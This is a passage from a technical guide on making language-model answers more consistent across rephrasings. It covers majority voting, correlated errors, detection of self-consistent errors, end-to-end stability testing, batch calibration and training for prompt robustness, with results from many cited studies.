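| 0.45 and 0.15 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.51 | 1 |

Voting can therefore produce the correct answer even when errors are frequent, if the errors are spread across different wrong answers. In the second row, the correct answer is only slightly less common than the most common wrong answer, so a vote among five answers is slightly more accurate than a single call, but a vote among a very large number would always be wrong.

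### Why the errors coincide

One cause is that the model lacks the fact. A model that hasn't learned where a minor politician was born may name the region's largest city however the question is worded. If there were no obvious guess, its answers would probably vary, and the disagreement would at least be visible.

A common misconception can also lead most phrasings to the same wrong answer. Many texts repeat the false claim that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and rewording a question doesn't change what the model learned from them. Raj and colleagues tested a consistency method on questions about misconceptions. It made text-davinci-003's answers far more consistent but hardly more accurate, which fits this account.

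A false premise can also make every phrasing fail in the same way. For example, "In which year did Brazil move its capital from Salvador to Brasília?" names the wrong city, since the capital moved from Rio de Janeiro. A faithful rephrasing has to keep the mistake, and a good equivalence check will reject any candidate that corrects it. The model may then answer 1960 on every call without correcting the user's false belief. A separate call can ask whether the question assumes anything untrue, although the model may get the same fact wrong.

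### The jury theorem and its missing assumption

People often justify voting with a theorem the mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a jury is right with the same probability, above one half, and the members err independently. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the jury grows.

If we applied this to the 100 questions, using the average accuracy of 67.5 percent, we would expect five votes to reach 80.2 percent instead of 70.7. The estimate is too high because the wordings' errors are not independent. A random wording fails on a random question 32.5 percent of the time, but once one wording has failed, a second fails on the same question 51.5 percent of the time, because the first failure is evidence that the question is hard.

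(For a single question, the five draws really are independent, because that is how the program chose them. What fails then, on a quarter of the questions, is the assumption that each vote is more likely right than wrong.)

A standard formula converts *k* votes whose errors have an average correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

In the example *r* is 0.28, so five votes are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and adding more votes never raises that above about 3.5. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report a similar loss among ten language models that act as judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which matches the formula. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came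 from different companies. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the average correlation isn't enough to predict how well a vote will do, because an error shared by most judges affects the vote differently from one confined to a few.

Agreement can count against a conclusion. *Too good to be true* (2016) models witnesses who identify a suspect, and finds that the probability of guilt falls after a certain number of unanimous identifications. Witnesses make mistakes, so perfect agreement among many suggests a fault in the procedure. This argument is weaker for a language model, which can easily answer a question about a well-known fact correctly under every wording. It applies better to questions where the builder knows the model's answers usually vary.

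### What repeated sampling shows

Two studies measure these errors by sampling one prompt many times, so they test self-consistency and not rephrasing.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted the questions on which voting lowers accuracy. Two small models each answered all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond 64 times, at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, the study compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over 64.

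| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowers expected accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Bahuguna formed the hypotheses using 47 of the questions and tested them on the other 151, where the share of harmed questions was 60.3 percent for Qwen and 65.6 percent for Llama. The result is therefore unlikely to come from searching the data for patterns.

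The count of harmed questions makes voting sound worse than it is, because it includes any loss, however small. If only 3 percent of the samples for a question are right, the vote will almost always be wrong, and the question counts as harmed even though the user has lost very little. A model with 34 percent accuracy on four-option questions will have many questions like this. Llama was barely above the 25 percent that random guessing would achieve. Overall, both models did slightly better with voting.

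Bahuguna then tried to predict when to vote. The program drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. For both models, accuracy was within 0.2 points of always voting, so the rule reduced the number of calls but did not avoid the harm from voting.

The model's probabilities didn't identify the right minority answers either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, it typically still gave its own option letter odds of more than 700 million to one. Within a question, correct samples were no more likely than incorrect ones to have a large margin. Averaging probabilities would help little here, because the model puts nearly all the probability on one answer once it has written out its reasoning. This analysis covers only Qwen, and Bahuguna added it after the original paper's peer review.

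Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used factual questions from the science benchmark SciQ and the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger proportion of their errors were therefore ones that voting can't correct. This may be why rephrasing barely helped Claude 4.5 Opus in the experiment by Kozodoi and colleagues.

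Tan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting errors. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. Each is the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detection method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of meanings among the samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
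| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The failure in the first row is expected by definition, because the researchers selected errors where the answers did not vary. The other rows are more informative because they show that neither the model's probabilities nor its own assessment of the answer separates these errors well from correct answers. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as causes, but they did not test either.

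### Whether rewording helps

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, took 200 questions from each of four financial datasets, three multiple-choice and one with calculated answers. They applied up to ten kinds of change, with three variants of each. The changes included paraphrasing, reordering the options, translating the question and adding irrelevant text. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the questions.

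The researchers scored the agreement between the original answer and the three variant answers as

1 − H / log n,

where *n* is the number of answers and *H* is their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are divided. The score is 1 when all agree and 0 when all differ. They treated 0.8 or more as high agreement.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
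| Low agreement | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Low-agreement answers were nearly six times as likely to be wrong, but the high-agreement group was so large that it still contained 60 percent of the errors. In 77.7 percent of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the rate of high-agreement errors hardly changes with the threshold, falling from 7.2 percent of all observations at 0.5 to 5.05 percent at 1.0. Much of this stability comes from how the score is calculated. With four answers, one that differs from the rest lowers the score to 0.59, so every threshold between 0.6 and 1.0 requires all four to agree.

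Several of the ten changes aren't rephrasings. The most relevant comparison is between the paraphrases and a condition that repeated the same question with different instructions for reasoning:

| | Paraphrased question | Repeated question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high agreement but wrong | 5.27% | 4.86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high agreement but wrong | 6.38% | 4.98% |
| Share of these errors identical throughout | 68.5% | 69.7% |

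Paraphrasing did not reduce these errors. The differences are small, and the repeated questions also varied somewhat in their prompts, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of rewording from that of resampling. Still, a large benefit from paraphrasing should have been visible.

Models can also stay confidently wrong when the instructions vary. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed samples collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, who each wrote their own prompt. For each question, they drew 50 answers from models in the GPT-4.1 family. A question counted as confidently wrong if at least 80 percent of the samples agreed and at most 30 percent were correct. With GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, 50 percent of questions were confidently wrong for at least one participant and 28 percent for all who ran them. "All" often means only two or three people, since an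 average of 2.5 participants covered the same question with the same model and method. Some of the questions also seem to have faulty answer keys.

Reordering the answer options broke up some of this agreement. Ding reordered the options of 48 questions twice. The majority answer had the same text under every order on only 35 percent of the questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56 percent for GPT-4.1. Some answers that seemed confident therefore partly reflected a preference for a position, which rotating the options can expose.

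The strongest evidence for rewording comes from work on detecting errors. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that answered "no" three times when asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", giving false factors such as 7 and 13. The model answered three rewordings correctly, including "Is the number 3691 prime?" The paper's method compares the original answer with answers to rewordings, and can also use a second model. On two sets of open-ended questions, its detection scores were 0.880 and 0.772, which were 0.138 and 0.067 higher than the scores from checking repeated samples.

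Their results on yes/no questions are higher, at 0.994 and 0.970, but one of the two question sets is weak evidence. It contains only prime numbers, so the correct answer is always yes, and a model that always said yes would make the method look perfect.

Rewording can expose an error that resampling repeats, as it also did with Kozodoi and colleagues' tariffs question, but their average gain over resampling was small. These results are only indirect evidence of how many self-consistent errors a set of checked rephrasings overturns. Rewording probably fixes a minority of them, mostly where the model answers many other wordings correctly and the original happens to be a bad one.

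### Checks on a labelled sample

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring high-agreement errors on a small labelled sample before relying on agreement in a new field. They propose reporting the error rate among accepted answers, the share of all errors that have high agreement, and how many of those are identical throughout. A builder who has run the original and several rephrasings on such a sample can look for these warning signs:

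- The same wrong answer leads on many questions. The share of questions on which the correct answer leads is an estimate of the most that further voting could achieve.
- The vote turns nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.
- Most of the remaining errors are unanimous, or come from one subject or type of question.
- Rewording a question rarely changes an answer that five samples of the original agree on.
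- The model favours an option position. In Ding's test, both models chose option D about 15 percent of the time, before and after reordering, although it was correct for a quarter of the questions.

Someone should also read the unanimous errors, because the answer key may be wrong. Ding mentions a question for which the key is B but GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered D.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate. At 90 percent accuracy, 200 questions produce about 20 errors. If 12 of these are unanimous, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent.

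### Bringing in new information

**Asking a different model** helps if it makes different mistakes, but the evidence on whether models do is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, by contrast, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items. Those 159 items make up roughly 70 percent of each model's consistent errors on the shared items, if each model was consistently wrong about as often there as on the whole set.

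Part of the difference probably comes from the format, since multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers. The models also differ in age and ability, and Tan and colleagues required agreement among 16 answers instead of four. In Ding's small comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of the 46 questions. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14, compared with about five expected by chance.

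Adding a second model's activations improved detection in Tan and colleagues' tests (last row of the detection table), by an amount that depended on the second model. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, the score rose from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger Llama's activations alone scored 0.874, so most of the improvement to 0.879 comes from using a stronger model. A builder who can run a stronger model may do better to ask it the question directly.

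Votes can be weighted by scores from a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), which studies problem-solving, argues that weighting raises the limit of a vote's accuracy as long as the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. In its experiments, the weighted vote consistently did better. However, slightly higher scores for correct answers change the result only when the vote is close. If the correct answer has a share of 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.7, the correct answer needs an average weight more than 2.3 times as high to win. For a factual question, the reward model must also have learned the fact or have a way to look it up.

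**Retrieval.** The system can search a trusted source and put the relevant passage in the prompt. This is the most direct remedy for a missing fact, and it can also correct a misconception or false premise if the passage addresses it. None of the studies above measures how many self-consistent errors retrieval corrects, so the case for it here rests mainly on this reasoning. The experiment by Li and colleagues showed that a model may keep its remembered answer even when the prompt contradicts it. If the retrieved passage is wrong, every call that includes it may also repeat the error.

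A system that uses these remedies only when the votes disagree will miss unanimous errors. Ding simulated a related policy, in which questions with low agreement went to a larger model. The policy's accuracy peaked at 36 percent, below the 40 percent from using GPT-4.1-mini for every question, partly because the larger model was no more accurate. It is safer to use the labelled sample to find subjects where unanimous errors are common, and to send questions on those subjects to retrieval even when every phrasing gives the same answer.

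## Testing whether the output has become more stable

To test whether the output has become more stable, a builder has to run the whole procedure on different users' wordings of the same question and compare the final answers. Agreement among the calls within one run doesn't measure this. Suppose one user asks which city Brasília replaced as the capital of Brazil. The system writes four rephrasings, and all five calls return Rio de Janeiro. Another user asks what the capital was immediately before Brasília, and all five calls return Salvador. Both votes are unanimous, but the users get different answers.

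Published figures can resemble this test but measure something else. Kozodoi and colleagues measured disagreement within a run. They also report that voting reduces "prediction variance", but their figures depend only on accuracy. If a method's accuracy is *a*, the standard deviation they report is √(a(1 − a)). For a single call on MMMU, *a* is 0.6608 and the result is 0.4734, which matches their table. Above 50 percent accuracy, any method that gets more questions right will therefore seem to reduce variance. On HLE, where accuracy was about 3 percent, getting more questions right makes variance seem to rise. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that rephrasing added variation there, but a rise in accuracy from 3 to 3.75 percent accounts for the whole increase.

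### The end-to-end test

1. Collect two or more wordings of each test question, preferably from different people.
2. Check by hand that they have the same meaning and the same correct answer.
3. Run the complete procedure separately from each wording, with new rephrasings each time, and keep only the final output.
4. Decide which outputs for each question match.
5. Calculate how often pairs of outputs agree.
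6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a single call from each wording.
7. Score both systems for accuracy as well, because a system can become more consistent by settling on wrong answers.

The test wordings shouldn't come from the system's own rephraser. If they did, they would resemble the rephrasings the system writes later, and the system would look more consistent than it will be with real users.

For a question with *m* wordings, sort the final outputs into groups of matching answers with sizes c₁, c₂ and so on. The share of pairs that agree is

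[c₁(c₁ − 1) + c₂(c₂ − 1) + …] / [m(m − 1)].

If single calls with five wordings return Rio three times and Salvador twice, the agreement is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4. If the voting system returns Rio four times and Salvador once, the agreement is 12/20, or 0.6. The result for the whole test is the average agreement over all questions.

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, calculates the same average in a different order. Liu first calculates the Pairwise Agreement Rate, the fraction of items that receive the same label under two prompts, and then averages it over all pairs of prompts.

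Stability is best measured by counting only answers that match exactly in meaning. Liu had two models rate political statements on a scale from true to "pants on fire", using 20 wordings of the instruction. When nearly matching ratings earned partial credit, agreement varied by only about 3 points between pairs of prompts. When only identical ratings counted, pairs of prompts agreed on just 46 to 71 percent of the statements. Liu calls the models stubbornly consistent, which seems too strong given such low agreement. The variation was small because most pairs of prompts disagreed about equally often.

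The test also needs enough questions to keep the margin of error small. With 300 questions, two wordings of each, and 80 percent agreement, the margin is about 4.5 percentage points either way. With more wordings per question, the margin should be calculated by resampling whole questions, because pairs of answers to the same question are not independent.

### How much agreement voting can add

Take a question with two possible answers, X and Y, and suppose that 70 percent of its wordings lead the model to X. Two users who each get a single call receive the same answer with probability

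0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

If the system instead draws five wordings at random for each user, X wins the vote 84 percent of the time, and the two outputs agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73. With fifteen wordings, X wins 95 percent of the time, and the outputs agree with probability of about 0.90.

| Wordings that favour X | Two single calls agree | Two five-vote outputs agree | Two fifteen-vote outputs agree |
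|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 57% | 66% |
| 70% | 58% | 73% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 98% | nearly 100% |

Voting does not make the output more stable when the model is evenly split between answers X and Y, because each is equally likely to win however many calls the system makes. Single calls also disagree most on these questions.

The figures in the table are the same whether X is right or wrong. If X is wrong, voting over five answers raises agreement from 58 to 73 percent but lowers accuracy from 30 to 16 percent.

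Real gains may be smaller, because rephrasings tend to resemble the user's wording. As a rough model, suppose that half the time a rephrasing gets the same answer as the user's wording, and otherwise it behaves like a random wording. The system votes over the answers to the original question and four rephrasings, and 70 percent of all wordings still favour X.

| | Random wordings | Rephrasings that resemble the original |
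|---|---|---|
| Two calls in the same run agree | 58% | 73% |
| Two users' final outputs agree | 73% | 61% |

When the rephrasings are close to the original question, the answers within a run agree more often, but the final outputs for different users agree less often. A builder who picks the rephraser with the highest agreement within a run could therefore pick the one that improves consistency between users the least.

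### Separating wording from chance and from matching

Two runs can differ even when the wording stays the same. *BT-APE* (2026), which deals with classifying software requirements, notes that this can happen even at temperature zero, although greedy decoding should in principle prevent it. The reasons include small variations in how graphics processors calculate and in how the provider batches requests. Some models also restrict the temperature setting. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, the researchers could adjust it for the GPT models only with reasoning turned off.

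The control is to run every wording at least twice. The results might look like this (the numbers are hypothetical):

| | Same wording, run twice | Different wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 97% | 80% | 17 points |
| Vote over rephrasings | 93% | 87% | 6 points |

Here voting has removed most of the effect of wording but added some randomness, because the system writes new rephrasings on every run. Someone who asks exactly the same question twice is now more likely to get two different answers. The system can avoid some of this randomness by storing the rephrasings and reusing them whenever it receives the same question.

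*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses a design of this kind for questions about H5N1 bird flu, running each prompt 30 times and also trying five reformulations of each question. For both models, average consistency was between 0.932 and 0.968 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the prompts were repeated or reformulated. These results are reassuring but not conclusive, because the reformulations mainly changed how the prompt asked the model to reason, and a score for overall similarity in meaning can stay high when two long answers differ on one fact.

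A fair test also includes self-consistency with the same number of calls. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), which studies models that control robots, explains how the two methods differ in bias and variance. Repeating one prompt *K* times divides the variance from sampling by *K* but leaves that wording's bias unchanged. Combining paraphrases replaces that bias with the average bias of several wordings. This helps only if the other wordings are no more biased than the original or their biases cancel out.

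In the robot experiments, the other wordings were more biased than the original instruction, and their biases did not cancel. The comparison favoured the original because the robot had been trained on it, whereas a user's wording of a factual question has no such advantage. Averaging can make answers more consistent even when it doesn't make them more accurate, as long as different users' sets of rephrasings have similar averages.

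Some evidence suggests that varied prompts also make a vote more repeatable. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a vote over twelve different prompts gave more stable verdicts from run to run than the best single prompt repeated twelve times. The researchers explain that when a model is unsure about a proof, the votes from the repeated prompt stay close to the threshold, so the verdict flips between runs. This resembles the even split in the table above. However, the twelve prompts checked different aspects of a proof, so they were not rephrasings of one another.

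Answer matching can distort the comparison too. If the voting system converts "USA" to "United States" but the single-call system does not, the voting system will appear more consistent for a reason unrelated to voting. The program should clean both sets of outputs the same way.

If a language model judges the matches, its prompt must stay fixed throughout the test. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy as a judge was 99.6 percent with a basic prompt and 82.3 percent with a longer one. A difference of that size could easily hide the effect of voting. A person should check a sample of the judge's matches and mismatches without knowing which system produced the answers.

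### Voted outputs under different instructions

Liu's other experiment comes closest to the end-to-end test. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B sorted 500 questions from the TREC dataset by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. Liu wrote 20 versions of the instruction, ten formal and ten conversational, and ran them at temperature zero. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6 to 80.8 percent across versions.

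Liu then took majority votes over groups of instructions and measured how often the voted labels agreed. For GPT-4o mini, agreement rose from 0.71 with one instruction to nearly 0.9 with five and 0.95 with ten. Accuracy also improved by about 9 percent with ten instructions.

The gain from voting across separately written questions would probably be smaller. Liu does not explain how the groups were drawn, but two random groups of ten from only 20 instructions would share five on average. At temperature zero, a shared instruction contributes the same vote to both groups, which makes their outputs agree more often. One person wrote all the instructions, and Liu acknowledges that different people's wordings might vary more. Lastly, the task was to classify questions rather than answer them.

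### Averaging, calibration and voting across formats

The largest comparison concerns layout. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on 52 tasks of up to 1,000 examples each. The tasks had two to four possible answers and covered mathematics, logic, text comprehension and the detection of harassment and stereotypes. The formats differed in capitalization, separators, spacing and the style of the option labels. The baseline prompt included two solved examples.

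One study measured the *spread* for each task, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across ten formats. It then tested whether each method reduced the average spread over the 52 tasks.

Probability averaging over five formats significantly reduced the spread on four of the eight models, but it lowered accuracy. Seleznyov and colleagues found that one format sometimes performed badly and distorted the average, just as one confident rephrasing outweighed the other two in the earlier X/Y example.

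**Batch calibration** works differently. It tries to correct a format's general preference for certain answers, using a batch of *B* questions in that format. For each possible answer *y*, the program subtracts the average log probability over the batch:

score(y) = log P(y | x) − (1/B) × [log P(y | x₁) + … + log P(y | x_B)].

The program then outputs the answer with the highest score. Suppose a format inclines a model toward "yes", so that the average log probabilities correspond to about 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". If the model gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4 on a particular question, the program outputs "no", because 0.6 is below average for "yes" in this format and 0.4 is above average for "no".

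This method significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all eight. It adds almost no computation, because it reuses probabilities the model has already calculated and needs no extra calls.

The weakness of batch calibration is that "yes" may have a high average because most of the correct answers are "yes". Seleznyov and colleagues tested this by making one answer correct for 90 percent of the examples. This affected every method, but batch calibration suffered most. They ranked five methods by a measure suited to unbalanced classes, with 1 as the best rank. Batch calibration's average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, while the ordinary prompt's improved from 2.9 to 2.7, so batch calibration fell behind the ordinary prompt.

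Batch calibration also requires every question in the batch to have the same set of possible answers, so it can correct a model's preference for option B in a multiple-choice test but cannot help with open questions, such as one about Brazil's former capital.

How the program reads the answer also matters here. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 0.015 when the program compared the probabilities of the listed answers, and about 0.16 when the model wrote its answer and the program looked for an exact match. Some of that instability may come from the matching, the problem that Hua and colleagues identified, but it still affects a system that relies on written answers.

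### Larger and newer models

Seleznyov and colleagues also ran ten of the tasks on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. They could not assume access to probabilities, so they replaced averaging with a majority vote over formats. The table gives average accuracy and spread, with two of the smaller models for comparison.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single format | 0.563 | 0.161 |
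| Qwen 2.5 7B | Single format | 0.605 | 0.190 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Single format | 0.741 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Majority vote | 0.742 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4.1 | Single format | 0.624 | 0.032 |
| GPT-4.1 | Majority vote | 0.625 | 0.018 |

Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and in nine of these by at least 44 percent. Accuracy hardly changed. Seleznyov and colleagues say voting did better than averaging because one bad format can't distort a vote as much as an average. That is plausible, but they did not run both rules on the same models, so the stronger models may also explain part of the difference.

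Even without voting, the two large models had much smaller average spreads than the small ones. A builder who can switch to a large model may therefore gain more stability by doing so than by voting. But on some tasks, the large models' accuracy still varied by 8 to 10 points between formats.

A smaller spread in accuracy is also weaker evidence of stability than higher agreement between outputs, because accuracy can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Any formats that two votes share will also make their results more similar, as in Liu's experiment.

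Measurements on newer models mostly compare single calls:

- *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label job tasks as exposed to automation or not. On 1,000 tasks, three rewordings of the instructions agreed with the original labels 88.7, 87.0 and 84.3 percent of the time.
- *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. Every model gave the same verdict on at least nine pairs, but with only ten pairs the uncertainty is about 20 points either way.
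- *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe an alien creature and scored how far the result departed from familiar life. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.26 with the original prompt and 6.57 with one of the five rewordings. That rewording asked for an organism on "a planet other than Earth", which may have pushed the model towards stranger answers.

Rewording therefore still changes the output of some recent models, although none of these tasks is a factual question with a short answer. Sampling repeatedly with the same wording may change the output very little. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five samples on 97.4 percent of the 77 questions in an official law-school admission test. When answers vary this little between samples, most differences between wordings on such questions would come from the wording itself. None of these studies compares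 the final outputs of votes that start from different users' wordings of the same question, so the effect of voting on a 2026 model's factual consistency remains largely unmeasured.

### Training the model instead

A builder who controls a model's weights can also train it to handle different wordings. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several ways to do this on four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 48 datasets and tested it on 11 others that had new kinds of tasks, using several prompt templates for each.

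The simplest methods changed only how the training examples were arranged. The baseline used one template per dataset. One-at-a-Time used all the templates but put only one in each batch, the group of examples used for a single model update. The scores below measure how much of the reference answer's wording the model's output reproduces in order, from 0 to 1. The gap is the score with the best template minus the score with the worst.

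| Model | Average score | Score with the worst template | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.514 → 0.563 | 0.308 → 0.449 | 0.310 → 0.199 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.479 → 0.534 | 0.210 → 0.363 | 0.419 → 0.271 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.634 → 0.653 | 0.416 → 0.462 | 0.337 → 0.298 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.639 → 0.645 | 0.519 → 0.493 | 0.211 → 0.230 |

The two small models improved considerably, especially with their worst templates. Qwen3-8B improved a little, and Llama 3.1 8B became slightly more sensitive to the template.

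Putting every template for an example in the same batch, to teach the model that they are equivalent, narrowed the gap further for the small models, but mostly by lowering their best scores. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that the templates pushed 57 to 64 percent of the model's parameters in conflicting directions, so the updates partly cancelled out.

They also tried two methods that reward consistency directly. PPCL penalises a model for giving different output probabilities under two wordings, and CoIN trains it to represent equivalent prompts similarly. Neither reliably beat the simpler methods. For example, PPCL made the Llama models' outputs more alike on the kinds of task used in training, but most of this advantage disappeared on new kinds of task.

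Sadrieh and Štefánik report that a gap of 40 to 57 percent of performance remained. The upper end appears to come from the baseline. When their scores are averaged over the four models, the baseline's gap is about 56 percent of its average score, compared with 40 to 47 percent for the methods that used several templates.

The remaining gap may also partly reflect the form of the answers, since the score depends on matching words. When the researchers had the baseline models rank a list of possible answers instead, the gap in accuracy was 0.14 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, though these figures aren't directly comparable with the gap in written answers because they use a different measure. The researchers prefer to score written answers, partly because ranking a fixed list can make a model seem less sensitive to wording than it is when writing its own.

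Seleznyov and colleagues tested training and averaging in the same experiment. Training on varied formats gave much higher accuracy than averaging, since the model had seen labelled examples of the same tasks. But training reduced the spread on only one of the eight models and increased it on another, while averaging reduced it on four. When the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary prompt.

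### Choosing between training and voting

Training makes sense when the builder controls the model, has labelled examples close to the questions users will ask, and expects many questions or needs fast replies. It is most promising for small models. The training examples should include wordings from several people, and the builder should test the result on wordings and subjects absent from the training data.

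Voting is better when the model belongs to someone else, when the builder expects to replace it soon, or when there are no suitable training examples. Majority vote is the safer rule if some rephrasings may be bad. For multiple-choice questions whose correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the options, batch calibration is worth trying first if the model returns probabilities.

When voting and training are both possible, cost can decide between them. At the example prices used earlier, voting with direct answers adds about $1.15 per thousand questions. If preparing the data and training the model cost $2,000, training would become cheaper after about 1.7 million questions, provided it made the answers as consistent as voting does. The builder has to pay for training again after changing the underlying model, so the calculation should include only the questions expected before that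 change.

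## Telling the user when the phrasings disagreed

Someone who asks the Brazilian question in two wordings and gets Rio de Janeiro from one and Salvador from the other learns that at least one answer is wrong. Combining answers makes this warning rarer. In the earlier example, where 70 percent of a question's wordings favour answer X, voting over fifteen wordings cuts the chance that two users get different answers from 42 percent to about 10 percent, whether or not X is right. Combining can therefore be criticised for hiding how much the model's answers depend on wording.

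Some users notice when an answer changes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 16 people think aloud while they answered factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. When ChatGPT contradicted itself, participants often asked further questions. One saw ChatGPT change the year of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, and reached the right answer after three more exchanges.

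The warning usually didn't keep participants from accepting a wrong answer, though. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants still ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. When they repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had repeated itself, but repetition by a single model is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

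The charge also concerns people who test systems from outside. Zhang, Cai and Chen, in *Beyond the Singular*, point out that benchmark evaluations often rely on deterministic answers or a single random sample, and so overlook how much a model's answers vary. A tester can normally measure this variation by asking more than once. But if the provider already combines fifteen answers, a tester who rewords the question above will see only the 10 percent disagreement. That result is correct for the system tested, but the tester would be wrong to expect the same stability from the model in a product that calls it only once per question.

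The average over many wordings is a better estimate of the model's answer to the underlying question than its response to the one wording the user chose. The system has also already computed how much the answers disagreed, so it can show this to the user.

### What an average leaves out

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, formalize the first reply. They define the model's answer distribution for a meaning as the average of its answer distributions for all the wordings that express it, weighted equally. This average is partly a matter of definition, because real users don't choose all wordings equally often, a rephraser produces some wordings more often than others, and different weights would give a different average. Whether the average is useful depends on how well it predicts errors.

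An average can also hide very different situations. Suppose that three rephrasings give Rio de Janeiro probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. For another question, all three give the leading answer 0.63. Both averages are about 0.63. To tell the cases apart, count a call as 1 if it returns that answer and 0 otherwise. The variance of the result then splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²,

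where pᵢ is the probability under rephrasing *i* and p̄ is the mean. The first part is the randomness that remains when the wording is fixed. The second comes from differences between the wordings.

| | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.63 each |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within wordings | 0.090 | 0.233 |
| Variance between wordings | 0.142 | 0 |
| Total | 0.232 | 0.233 |
| Share due to wording | 61% | 0% |

If the model is close to decided under every wording but one wording gives a different answer from the rest, that wording needs checking. If the model is undecided under every wording, looking the fact up is more likely to help than further rewording.

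An ordinary vote can hide this difference or misrepresent it. If the program takes one greedy answer per rephrasing, the vote is 2–1 in the first case and unanimous in the second, even though the model is undecided in the second. If it samples one answer per rephrasing, the expected vote share is the same in both cases. To separate the two parts of the variance, the program needs either the model's answer probabilities or at least two samples per rephrasing.

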